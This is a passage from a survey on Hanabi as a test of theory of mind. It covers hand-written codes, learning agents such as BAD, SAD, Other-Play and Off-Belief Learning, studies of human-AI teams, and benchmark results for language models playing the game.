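A finesse gets two cards played for one token. Suppose that Ana ignores Ben and tells Cleo which of her cards is a 2.

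1. Cleo assumes that Ana wants her to play the 2. The only 2 that fits on a stack is the white one, so she concludes, wrongly, that she holds the white 2.
2. Ben, who plays before Cleo, can see that her card is the red 2. He expects her to make this mistake and cost the team a life.
3. Ben knows that Ana can see the red 2 as well, and that she doesn't want to lose a life. Her hint makes sense only if the red 2 will be playable by Cleo's turn.
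4. For that to happen, Ben must hold the red 1 himself, in some predictable place such as his most recently drawn card. He plays that card without having received any hint about it.
5. Cleo plays her 2, which now fits on the red stack.

Ben has to work out what Cleo will falsely believe, and then what Ana must have expected him to conclude from it. Bard and colleagues think players could do this without any established convention if they assume everyone is trying to be useful. This is the best case for Hanabi as a test of theory of mind.

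### Replacing the reasoning with a code

A team can also do very well without this kind of reasoning. *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (Cox, De Silva and colleagues, 2015) adapts a puzzle about hats to Hanabi. Five people each wear a red or a blue hat and see every hat but their own. They guess their own colours aloud, one after another. If they agree beforehand that the first person will guess "blue" when the other four wear an odd number of blue hats, and "red" otherwise, the other four can work out their own colours. The second person counts the blue hats on the remaining three. If that number is odd when the first guess was "blue", or even when it was "red", the second person's hat is red. Otherwise it is blue. The first person has an even chance of being right, so the group averages 4.5 correct guesses out of five.

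The trick also works with more than two colours. In five-player Hanabi, a hint can go to any of four partners and can be about colour or rank, which makes eight forms. A hint can therefore carry a number from 0 to 7. Cox and colleagues number the forms like this, counting partners clockwise from the player who gives the hint:

| Number | Form of the hint | Meaning as a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
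| 0, 1, 2, 3 | Rank hint to the first, second, third or fourth partner | Play your first, second, third or fourth card |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | Colour hint to the first, second, third or fourth partner | Discard your first, second, third or fourth card |

A fixed rule assigns each hand one numbered recommendation. It gives priority to playing a playable 5, then to playing the playable card of lowest rank, then to discarding a card the team no longer needs. Every player knows the rule and can work out the recommendation for each hand they can see. The player giving the hint adds up the four partners' numbers, divides by 8 and sends the remainder.

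Suppose the recommendations are 3, 0, 6 and 5. They add up to 14, which leaves a remainder of 6, so the player gives a colour hint to the third partner. Each partner then subtracts the recommendations of the other three, adding 8 if the result is negative:

| Partner | Sees | Calculates | Does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 + 6 + 5 = 11 | 6 − 11 = −5, so 3 | Plays the fourth card |
| Second | 3 + 6 + 5 = 14 | 6 − 14 = −8, so 0 | Plays the first card |
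| Third | 3 + 0 + 5 = 8 | 6 − 8 = −2, so 6 | Discards the third card |
| Fourth | 3 + 0 + 6 = 9 | 6 − 9 = −3, so 5 | Discards the second card |

One token has given four players a personal instruction each. It doesn't matter which colour the player names, and nobody has to ask why.

The instructions can go out of date. If two partners each hold a red 2, the hint may lead both to play it, and the team loses a life when the second one does. Cox and colleagues therefore add rules about when to obey. A player follows an instruction to play if nobody has played a card since the hint, or if one person has and the team has made fewer than two errors. A player told to discard gives a new hint instead whenever a token is left. With these rules, the team often makes two errors but never a third. It averaged 23.00 points over a million simulated games.

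Their second strategy uses the same arithmetic to describe cards instead of recommending actions. The players agree on which card in each hand is most likely to be playable and divide its possible identities into eight groups. The card's holder then works out the right group from the number. In one example a card has 16 possible identities. The three that the team no longer needs form one group, six others get a group each, and the last seven share the eighth. Even in the worst case, a second hint identifies any card the team still needs. This strategy averaged 24.68 points and got a perfect score in about 76% of games. Cox and colleagues also simulated players who cheat by looking at their own cards and follow a simple rule, and these players averaged 24.87.

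Bard and colleagues tested two programs built on these ideas. HatBot, which recommends actions, scored 22.56 with five players. WTFWThat, Jeff Wu's variant of the second strategy, scored 24.89 with five players, 24.83 with four and 24.20 with three, but only 19.45 with two. The code loses its main advantage in a two-player game because there is only one partner to inform.

People could learn HatBot's code with some effort, and Cox and colleagues recommend trying it at a game night. The second strategy requires too much bookkeeping for human players.

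### The Bayesian Action Decoder

The code was weak with two players, so learning algorithms had room to improve on it there. Bard and colleagues trained a standard actor-critic program for 20 billion steps. It scored 22.73 with two players, slightly less than SmartBot, and only 16.80 with five.

*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced BAD, a program for two-player Hanabi that explicitly tracks what each action reveals. It uses a public belief, the probability of each possible identity of each hidden card given only what both players know. Both players calculate this belief from the same information, so they always get the same answer.

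On each turn, the following happens:

1. From the public belief, a neural network produces a plan for the player whose turn it is. The plan covers every hand the partner might have, and assigns an action to each. Both players know the whole plan.
2. The player looks at the partner's actual hand and takes the action that the plan assigns to it.
3. Both players rule out every hand for which the plan would have led to a different action.

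If $h$ is a possible hand, $B(h)$ its probability before the turn, $\hat{\pi}$ the plan and $u$ the action taken, the third step is

$$P(h \mid u) \propto \mathbb{1}[\hat{\pi}(h) = u] \, B(h)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the plan assigns action $u$ to hand $h$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the partner's newest card is equally likely to be a red 1, a blue 1, a green 3 or a white 4, and only the 1s are playable. If the plan is to hint yellow when that card is playable and to discard otherwise, a yellow hint rules out the green 3 and the white 4. The red 1 and the blue 1 then have a probability of one half each, even though neither is yellow.

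BAD has to approximate the calculation, because two players can hold about $6.2 \times 10^{13}$ combinations of hands at the start. It keeps separate probabilities for each card and estimates the effect of an action from a sample of hands, 3,000 in training and 20,000 in the final tests. During training it also has to try new plans, so the two players share a random seed to pick the same plan at the same time.

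BAD averaged 24.174 points over 100,000 games and got a perfect score in 58.6% of them. This average counts the points earned in lost games, as Foerster and colleagues did when they trained BAD. If lost games score zero, the average is 23.917.

Some of its conventions are easy to interpret. A hint about red or yellow usually means the partner's newest card is playable, and in over 80% of cases the partner played that card next. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the information players had about their cards came from conventions, and the rest from the literal content of hints and counting cards.

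David Wu, who wrote FireFlower, reviewed some of BAD's games and could explain most of its hints in human terms. The program discards its newest card by default, so its partner will hurry to protect that card if it is a 5 or the last copy of a useful card. If the partner does anything else, the program infers that the card is safe to discard. Wu also found a game in which a discard implied that a certain card in the other player's hand was almost certainly red, though this information had no immediate use. He thought BAD was better than people at remembering such inferences, but he noticed mistakes near the end of games. In one, a player wasted a turn on a hint that misled its partner into discarding a useful 4.

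### The Simplified Action Decoder

BAD is complicated and needs a lot of computation. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, identified the main problem BAD solves and found a way to solve it with less computation, known as SAD.

A learning agent has to try random actions now and then to discover better ones. In Hanabi this also confuses its partner, who can't tell a deliberate hint from a random one. If the agent acts at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and has $|U|$ actions to choose from, the chance that it takes action $u$ when the partner holds hand $h$ is

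$$P(u \mid h) = (1 - \varepsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[u = u^*(h)] + \frac{\varepsilon}{|U|}$$

where $u^*(h)$ is the action it considers best. Suppose that there are 20 actions, that $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and that only 1% of the hands the partner might hold would make a certain hint the best action. Without random actions, the hint would prove that the partner holds one of those hands. With them, the chance is only about 65%, because a random hint is rare but the other 99% of hands are so much more common. A convention is hard to learn if its signals are this unreliable.

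SAD lets each agent choose two actions each turn during training. The agent plays the first, which may be random. The second is the action it considers best, which has no effect on the game but is visible to its partner. After training, the agents stop acting at random, so the two actions are always the same and the extra information is no longer needed.

Each SAD agent has a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one turn to the next. SAD does not calculate a public belief, but Hu and Foerster expect the network to learn a rough equivalent. In one version, they also train it to predict hidden information about the game. With two players, the best of 13 training runs scored 24.01 without this prediction task and 24.08 with it. The task made the results worse with three or more players.

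The baselines did nearly as well. The best run of ordinary Q-learning, in which each agent learns independently to estimate the value of its own actions, scored 23.97 with two players. It used the same kind of recurrent network but had neither SAD's extra action nor BAD's public belief. SAD's advantage was larger with five players, 23.01 against 21.29, but it was still well behind WTFWThat. Hu and Foerster suggest this may be because SAD doesn't deliberately explore different conventions.

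### Search during the game

These programs choose each action almost instantly, using what they learned in training. Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, added a search called SPARTA, which a program runs before it moves. The search starts from a blueprint, a complete policy that the whole team has agreed on, which can be a trained network or a hand-written program.

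In the simplest version, only one player searches. That player works out which hands it might hold, given that its partners have followed the blueprint so far. For each possible action, it simulates many games to the end, with everyone following the blueprint after that action, and then takes the action with the highest average score. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, a 2021 paper on a related method, notes that this search never does worse than the blueprint with enough simulations, and usually does much better in practice.

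If several players search, they can mislead each other. Suppose a hint means "play your newest card" under the blueprint, but a player chose it for a different reason found during search. A partner who reads it by the blueprint will draw the wrong conclusion. Grooten, Poot and colleagues (2022) explain in *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* that the players avoid this by repeating each other's searches with a random seed shared before the game. Each player then knows how its partner arrived at an action and what the action implies.

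SPARTA looks only one move ahead before it returns to the blueprint. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) points out that searching one move for each of two players would mean comparing about $20^{20}$ joint policies. Its method, RL Search, retrains the policy network a little during the game instead of comparing every option. RL Search did better than SPARTA in ordinary two-player Hanabi, but the gain was much larger in a harder variant with only two hint tokens, probably because the blueprint for the ordinary game leaves little to improve.

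These are average self-play scores. The last row combines the best results that Grooten and colleagues found, which came from RL Search on a Q-learning blueprint for two players and from SPARTA on WTFWThat for more than two. In all the other rows, lost games score zero.

| Program | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 |
| WTFWThat | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
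| Actor-critic | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
| BAD | 23.92 | – | – | – |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 23.97 | 23.69 | 22.76 | 21.29 |
| SAD | 24.01 | 23.93 | 23.81 | 23.01 |
| Best with search | 24.62 | 24.83 | 24.96 | 24.94 |

### Whether these scores show theory of mind

Hu and Foerster describe Hanabi as "entirely focused on theory of mind", and the methods above arguably involve some. To interpret a hint, BAD computes what its partner would have done if the cards had been different. Ben does the same when he reasons that Ana would have pointed out the blue 1 if his red card weren't playable. Foerster and colleagues call this reasoning closely related to how people reason about each other. SPARTA also has to infer what a partner's past actions reveal. Bard and colleagues thought it suggestive that BAD, which tracks beliefs explicitly, did so much better than their other learning agents.

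But BAD's beliefs are about cards. It has no uncertainty about how its partner thinks, because both players have the same policy and know the current plan in full. Ben has to work out what Ana is trying to achieve, while BAD only has to look up which hands go with its partner's action. Because it uses a public belief, BAD also doesn't have to reason about what its partner believes about its own beliefs, and so on. Foerster and colleagues present this as an advantage, since such nested reasoning often takes too much computation, but a finesse depends on it.

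The hat-guessing programs make the objection stronger. With three or more players, the best scores come from adding search to a code that Wu wrote by hand. A player using HatBot's version works out its instructions by subtraction, and would get the same instructions if the hint came from a machine with no beliefs or aims. The more advanced code does keep track of what other players know. For instance, if Ana holds the yellow 5, the other players can see it and so know that they don't have it, but Ana doesn't know that they know this. The code therefore uses only public information when it divides up a card's possible identities. This is a limited form of perspective-taking, but Cox and colleagues worked it out in advance and the program only applies it.

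Ordinary Q-learning matched BAD's score without an explicit belief about its partner's choices, so a two-player score of about 24 doesn't require one. The comparison is slightly unfair to BAD, which trained under the more forgiving scoring rule. The Q-learning network received probabilities for its own cards, but these came only from the literal content of hints and from counting cards. It had to learn by itself to infer anything more from its partner's choices. The score doesn't show whether it learned something like BAD's belief update or only which responses tend to score well after which hints.

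Fuchs, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*, tested more directly whether nested beliefs help. They gave a learning agent estimates of its own hand and of what its partner believed about the partner's hand. These estimates alone did not improve on the baseline. The agent improved when they also rewarded it for hints that brought the partner's estimated belief closer to the truth, with a gain of about two points in the five-player game. The beliefs were therefore useful for deciding which hints to reward, but there is little sign that the agent could use them without that reward. Training was also fairly short, at 100 million steps, so the experiment doesn't show what a stronger agent would do with the same information.

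People use conventions too, and a practised team may play a finesse out of habit. But a person can often make sense of a helpful hint that no convention covers, as beginners do in their first game. Self-play hardly tests this, because the partner always uses the same conventions. SmartBot, for example, assumes that all its partners are also SmartBot, and when they aren't, it can rule out every possible identity for one of its cards. The learning agents that Bard and colleagues tested had a similar weakness, and most scored far lower with partners from other training runs.

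## Hanabi with unfamiliar partners and people

To find out how much self-play scores depend on familiar partners, Bard and colleagues tested the ten best of 50 separately trained actor-critic agents, along with the best agent trained with Rainbow, another learning algorithm. Every pair played 1,000 two-player games. Each agent averaged at least 20 points with a copy of itself. With a different partner its score fell sharply, and some agents scored almost nothing with any other agent. The same thing happened in four-player games when one agent joined three copies of another.

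The agents had learned conflicting codes. One used colour hints to mean that the partner's fourth card was safe to discard, while another used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play. Lost games score zero here, so a few misread hints can reduce a game's score to nothing. The agents also could not learn from the sample games that the ad hoc challenge provides, so the results show only whether their codes happened to match.

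Separate runs of Rainbow, however, learned nearly the same strategy, which was mostly to hint at a rank when the partner's newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect that this is partly because a Rainbow agent remembers only the last action, which leaves it few strategies to choose from. Agents from different runs can therefore agree just because their training leads them to the same habits.

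### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues, whose lever game appeared earlier, designed a training method called Other-Play for playing with unfamiliar partners. It uses a game's symmetries, the ways of relabelling it that leave it essentially unchanged. In Hanabi, the colour names can be swapped as long as the new names apply to every card and hint. The five colours can be relabelled in 120 ways.

Self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-Play instead looks for

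$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy under a random one. In practice, the program draws a relabelling for each player at the start of every training game, so a card that looks red to one player may look blue to the other.

Two agents might use the five colours to stand for the five positions in a hand, so that "red" means "play your first card" and "yellow" means "play your second card". After a random relabelling, a colour keeps its name only one time in five, so the partner usually plays the wrong card. Ranks are not relabelled, so a code based on them works every time. Training therefore favours ranks, and Other-Play agents usually use them to tell a partner to play a card.

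Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, the self-play method described earlier. They also tested a task in which the agent learns to predict whether each of its own cards is playable or safe to discard. They trained 12 agents of each kind, with four network designs:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
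| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't show how badly plain SAD plays with unfamiliar partners. The prediction task alone helped more than Other-Play alone. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on what they can be confident about, which is less likely to depend on private conventions.

Other-Play prevents arbitrary choices between colours, but agents can still make other arbitrary choices. One agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a code that works however the colours are relabelled. The designer also has to specify the symmetries for the algorithm.

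Cross-play usually pairs agents from the same program that differ only in their random seeds, whereas in the original problem independent designers each write their own program. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) imitated these differences by varying details such as the network design and the learning rate schedule. They used Other-Play in another cooperative game, Yokai, and kept the 11 versions that played competently. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. For Other-Play at least, the usual test seems to be a fair substitute for pairing agents from different designers, provided that both designers use Other-Play.

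### Off-Belief Learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) controls how an agent interprets its partner's moves. It separates a hint's literal content, which the paper calls grounded information, from anything a player infers from a convention.

Off-Belief Learning, or OBL, starts from a fixed policy $\pi_0$, such as choosing moves at random, and trains a new policy $\pi_1$ under two assumptions:

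- **About the past:** every move so far came from $\pi_0$. The agent uses this assumption to work out which cards it might hold.
- **About the future:** everyone will follow $\pi_1$ from now on. The agent uses this assumption to decide what to do.

If $\tau^i$ is what player $i$ has seen and done so far, the value of the player's position is

$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\left[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\right]$$

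Here $\tau$ is a possible full history of the game, including the hidden cards, and $B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)$ gives the probability of each such history if everyone had played $\pi_0$. When $\pi_0$ is random, a hint about green means only that the card is green, because a random player has no reason to choose one hint over another.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a small game in which only Alice can see whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. She can signal to her partner, Bob, with a light, which loses no points, or remove a barrier so that he sees the pet, which loses the team 5 points. She can also end the game and score 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and score 0.5.

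Agents trained by self-play use the light. Some pairs learn that "on" means "dog" and others that it means "cat", so when Hu and colleagues mixed the pairs, about half of the new pairs scored 10 and the rest scored −10. An OBL Bob treats the light as random, which makes a guess worth 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5. Alice can predict this, so she compares 0.5 for using the light, 1 for ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 for removing the barrier. She removes the barrier, and the pair scores 5 even if they trained separately.

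The assumption about the future is essential. If Alice also expected Bob's next move to be random, removing the barrier would waste 5 points, so she would end the game. This happened with cognitive hierarchies, a rival method in which each level learns the best response to the level below.

Hu and colleagues prove that OBL has a single solution for any given $\pi_0$, as long as the agent chooses its actions with a little randomness. The reasoning works backwards from the end of the game. At the last move, $\pi_0$ determines what the player believes, and therefore how good each action is. The policy for the last move then determines the values at the move before it, and so on. Separate training runs should therefore reach the same policy, apart from errors in learning. The proof requires players to take turns. If two players must pick matching levers at the same moment, OBL faces the same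 problem as self-play, unless the designer puts their choices in some order.

Conventions can then return in a controlled way. Level 2 interprets past moves as if a level 1 agent had made them, level 3 as if a level 2 agent had, and so on. These are the average scores in two-player Hanabi, where the human proxy is a program trained to imitate people's games:

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With a human proxy |
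|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| OBL level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| OBL level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| OBL level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| OBL level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

In the two-player game, a level 1 agent can score nearly 21 points without inferring anything from its partner's choices, so conventions and inference account for about three points of the self-play scores. Level 1 agents already knew the colour and rank of over 60% of the cards they played.

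OBL still does better with some partners than with others. Paired with an agent that mainly used colour hints, OBL level 4 scored 21.78 and Other-Play scored 4.05. Paired with an Other-Play agent that used rank hints, level 4 scored 14.46, slightly less than level 2.

### How much OBL reasons about its partner

A level 1 agent doesn't infer why its partner chose a particular hint, and that inference is what makes Hanabi look like a test of theory of mind. When Ana points out Ben's red card in the earlier example, a level 1 Ben would learn only that the card is red. But a level 1 agent does consider its partner's situation when it gives a hint, because it has to predict what the partner will do with the new information.

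Level 2 restores one step of inference. If a partner passes up a move that looks good, a level 2 agent infers that the partner can probably see something wrong with it. Hu and colleagues compare this to theory of mind in people, who usually take only a few such steps. However, the agent never has to work out how its partner thinks, because the training method fixes that in advance. Hu and colleagues point out that people often adapt to each other and introduce conventions during a game, which OBL doesn't capture.

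*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how far players go beyond the literal content of hints. For every card a player plays, the paper calculates the chance that the play would fail, given only the hints and the cards the player can see. If the card is equally likely to be any of eight remaining cards, and three of those are playable, the chance of failure is 5/8. The convention gap is the average of these chances minus the actual failure rate.

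| Players | Expected failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBL level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| OBL level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| People with hand-written programs | 39.1% | 22.7% | 16.4 |

The people who played each other used hanab.live, a site whose community publishes its conventions, so they probably rely on conventions more than casual players do. When they played cards that no hint had pointed to, only 22.3% of those plays failed, against an expected 68.5%. When people played with the programs, 84.3% of such plays failed, against an expected 72.2%. People may have wrongly read meaning into the hints a program did not give.

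If the shuffle is fair and nobody has outside information, a gap shows that the partner's choices conveyed more than their literal content, but not how the player used them. Fukushima and colleagues got a gap of 15.5 points from a simple program that plays whatever card a hint points to, paired with a partner whose hints point to playable cards. A large gap could therefore come from reasoning about intentions or from following a fixed rule.

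### Tests with people

Hu and colleagues (2020) asked 20 members of a board game club to each play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a SAD agent trained by self-play. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the SAD agent. These averages include points scored in games where the team lost all three lives, which happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the SAD agent. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

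In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) also asked people what they thought of their teammates. They compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, the hand-written program described earlier, and expected people to prefer Other-Play and score higher with it. Each of 29 participants played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which, and the order varied. Participants rated the agent on a seven-point scale after every game and compared the two agents at the end.

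The agents' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, felt better understood by it and thought it was the better player. They expressed a preference on all of the eight final questions except the one about mental effort. One participant complained about the Other-Play agent: "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

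The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play lower than the novices did on measures such as teamwork and comfort. The two groups rated SmartBot similarly. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, but all three still preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

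Siu and colleagues suggest that an unpredictable partner prevents experts from using what they know about the game. They also note that Other-Play is designed for a partner who has prepared for strangers in the same way, whereas people usually discuss conventions before a game and review it afterwards. The sample was small and the decks weren't matched, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in scores. But it shows that a person can score well with an agent and still consider it a bad teammate.

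A larger follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), had 241 participants and included SmartBot and several levels of OBL. The team's final score predicted people's preferences less well than measures from games between AI agents, such as how varied an agent's actions were and how well it played with other agents.

Coordinating with strangers is hard for people too. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared two agents trained with human data with experts who had each played Hanabi for over 500 hours. Both agents outscored the experts when paired with a wide range of unfamiliar players. The experts did better when their partners were also experts, though there were few games of each kind. Many advanced players mostly play with people they know, so this setting was also unusual for the experts.

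### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat. For *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built human proxies that other researchers could use instead. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live and trained networks to predict the players' moves. Programs that only imitate people play badly in unfamiliar situations. In self-play, the three-player imitators scored zero in 66–76% of games.

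Dizdarević and colleagues therefore trained the imitators further by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human play:

$$L = (1 - \lambda)\, L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{imitator}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{proxy}})$$

Training reduces $L$, whose first term is the usual reinforcement learning objective and whose second term measures how far the proxy's choices differ from the imitator's. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The trained proxies scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games. The two-player proxies' top choice matched the human player's move 63% of the time, slightly less often than the imitators' did. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people do.

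Researchers can train on 3,079 of the human games, but the rest of the data and the proxies themselves are private. Each entrant registers in advance and gets 1,000 games with the proxies through an online interface. These are the first two-player results, with lost games scoring zero:

| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| OBL level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to an imitator | 19.41 | 20 |
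| Best response to many self-play agents | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Imitation, then self-play | 12.76 | 15 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 0 |
| Human proxies | 22.76 | 23 |

OBL came closest to the proxies' own score without using human data. Other-Play's median is much higher than its mean because it often coordinated well but also lost many games outright. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, averaged 9.91 over 100 games when its instructions described the human conventions.

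Dizdarević and colleagues also asked each agent to predict people's moves in games it hadn't seen. The pure imitator made the best predictions but got the lowest score with the proxies. The agent trained as a best response to an imitator was among the worst predictors but had the second-highest score, so an agent evidently doesn't have to play like people to play well with them.

The proxies represent a particular kind of player, because all the games followed H-Group, a published set of conventions, although players mix and adapt these. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the proxies with people, so a high score is evidence of compatibility with these conventions but not direct evidence of compatibility with human partners.

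### R3D2, an agent that reads the game as text

In most Hanabi programs, the network receives the state of the game as a long string of bits. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) describes the state in words instead. Its agent, R3D2, uses a small language model to process the descriptions of the state and of each possible action, then estimates how good each action is. The same network can play games with two to five players, while earlier agents needed a separate network for each number of players.

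R3D2 learns by ordinary self-play, yet it scored about as well in two-player cross-play as in self-play. Its cross-play scores fell in larger games, where more unfamiliar agents have to work together. It played better with OBL agents than ordinary self-play or Other-Play agents did, and a version trained on all game sizes at once did even better with other kinds of agent. Sudhakar and colleagues did not test R3D2 with people.

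"A Generalist Hanabi Agent" suggests that describing the game in text helps R3D2 because two situations that differ only in colour have nearly the same description, so the network tends to treat them alike. R3D2's handling of actions also matters, since an agent that read the same text but chose from a fixed list of actions did worse in cross-play. R3D2 has no explicit model of its partner and makes no special assumption about strangers. As with Rainbow, separate runs seem to agree because something in their design leads them to similar conventions.

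### Strangers who share the score

A high score with strangers shows that an agent doesn't depend on a private code, which a high self-play score can't show. What else it shows depends on who the strangers are, since partners from other runs of the same algorithm are strangers in only a limited sense. Other-Play agents scored about 22 with partners from other Other-Play runs but about 14 with Dizdarević and colleagues' proxies.

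Even a stranger in Hanabi wants the same thing as the agent. Ben can assume that Ana's hint is meant to help him because she gains a point whenever he does. In a finesse, Ana deliberately leads Cleo to a false belief, but Cleo benefits too. The methods above also assume a shared goal. Other-Play maximises a score that both players receive, and OBL treats every future move as serving that score. If Ana instead gained a point whenever Ben lost a life, she could hint at an unplayable card so that he would think it was safe to play. Ben would then have to infer her goal as well as what she knew.

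The participants in Siu and colleagues' study distrusted the Other-Play agent. They doubted that it understood them and would act sensibly, but had no reason to suspect it of working against them. Hu and colleagues (2021) leave to future work games in which the players' interests differ.

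## Hanabi played by language models

A language model can play Hanabi without being trained specifically to play it. It receives the rules and the current position as text, usually writes out some reasoning, and picks a move from a list of legal ones. It may also have learned some Hanabi conventions from strategy guides in its training text.

Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 models this way, all from 2025 or earlier. Eight were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Each model played ten games at each table size from two to five players. In each game, copies of the same model filled every seat, and all the models played the same shuffled decks.

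### Three levels of help

The models played under three prompting set-ups, which differ in how much they have to work out about who knows what.

- **Watson** gives the model the cards it can see, the discard pile, the remaining tokens and whatever hints have directly revealed to each player. Without the part about other players' knowledge, models gave redundant hints.
- **Sherlock** adds deductions from the game software, which lists every colour and rank that each card could still be. If a red hint points only to a player's second card, for example, red disappears from the list for that player's first card. Sherlock also includes strategy advice and an instruction to calculate probabilities before moving.
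- **Mycroft** leaves out both the lists and the other players' knowledge. The model has to write its own notes on what each player can deduce, and it gets those notes back on its next turn.

### Scores

With Watson, reasoning models generally averaged more than 13 points out of 25 and non-reasoning models fewer than 10. Sherlock widened the gap. It added 2.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.6 for o4-mini, and lowered the score of every non-reasoning model except Mistral Medium 3, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet losing 4.1 points.

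Ramesh and colleagues found that the best models scored about 15 points overall. The highest scores with Sherlock were a little better, such as Grok-3-mini's 18.0 with three players and 17.4 with four. That is roughly the 25th percentile of 80,699 human games from the website BoardGameGeek, and well below the 23 or 24 points that specialised programs reach.

Much of the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models has little to do with understanding partners. Non-reasoning models often lost all their lives early, and the instruction to calculate probabilities confused them. In one game, a model played a green 5 when the green stack had only reached 2. Its stated reason was that this would raise the score by three, although the prompt required cards to be played in order.

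Even the language models' best scores don't require much inference from a partner's choices. A level 1 Off-Belief Learning agent, which takes hints only at face value, averages nearly 21 points with two players. That average counts lost games as zero, while the language models' scores include points earned before a loss.

The models scored lower in Mycroft than in Sherlock, which shows how much they depended on the software's bookkeeping. The drop was about 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini, and about 3.7 each for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ramesh and colleagues also had o4-mini rate the models' notes from some five-player games against the software's deductions. It gave low overall ratings, 0.46 for Grok-3-mini's notes and 0.25 for its own. A model that loses track of the hints its partner has received will have trouble working out what the partner believes.

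### Removing the deductions

One experiment with Grok-3-mini tested whether the lists of possible cards were useful. It began with the prompt that Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had used in *SPIN-Bench*, a broader test of planning and social reasoning. The model played the same five-player deck ten times with each prompt:

| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| SPIN-Bench prompt, with the lists | 14.5 |
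| SPIN-Bench prompt, without the lists | 15.4 |
| Watson | 12.2 |
| Sherlock | 16.1 |

If Grok-3-mini had relied on the lists, it should have done worse without them. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that it wasn't using them effectively. The experiment gives no evidence that the lists helped, but the rise of 0.9 points is too small to show that they did harm, since it comes from ten runs on a single deck. One game that ended at 3 points also lowered Watson's average considerably.

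So a model can have an accurate account of what each player knows and still not use it. The learning agent that Fuchs and colleagues trained also gained nothing from belief estimates alone. The model may have scored higher with Sherlock because it was told to use the lists, but Sherlock also added strategy advice.

Encouraging a model to think about its partner's intentions can even hurt its play. In another experiment, several copies of Grok-3-mini advised a final copy on each move, and one of them inferred teammates' intentions from past moves. In two-player games, its speculation made scores erratic, with one game reaching 23 points and a few ending below 10, so Ramesh and colleagues dropped this adviser from the two-player version.

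### One model, several scores

The original results from SPIN-Bench, published in March 2025, show how unstable these scores can be:

| Model | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 16.4 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 11.3 | 13.0 |
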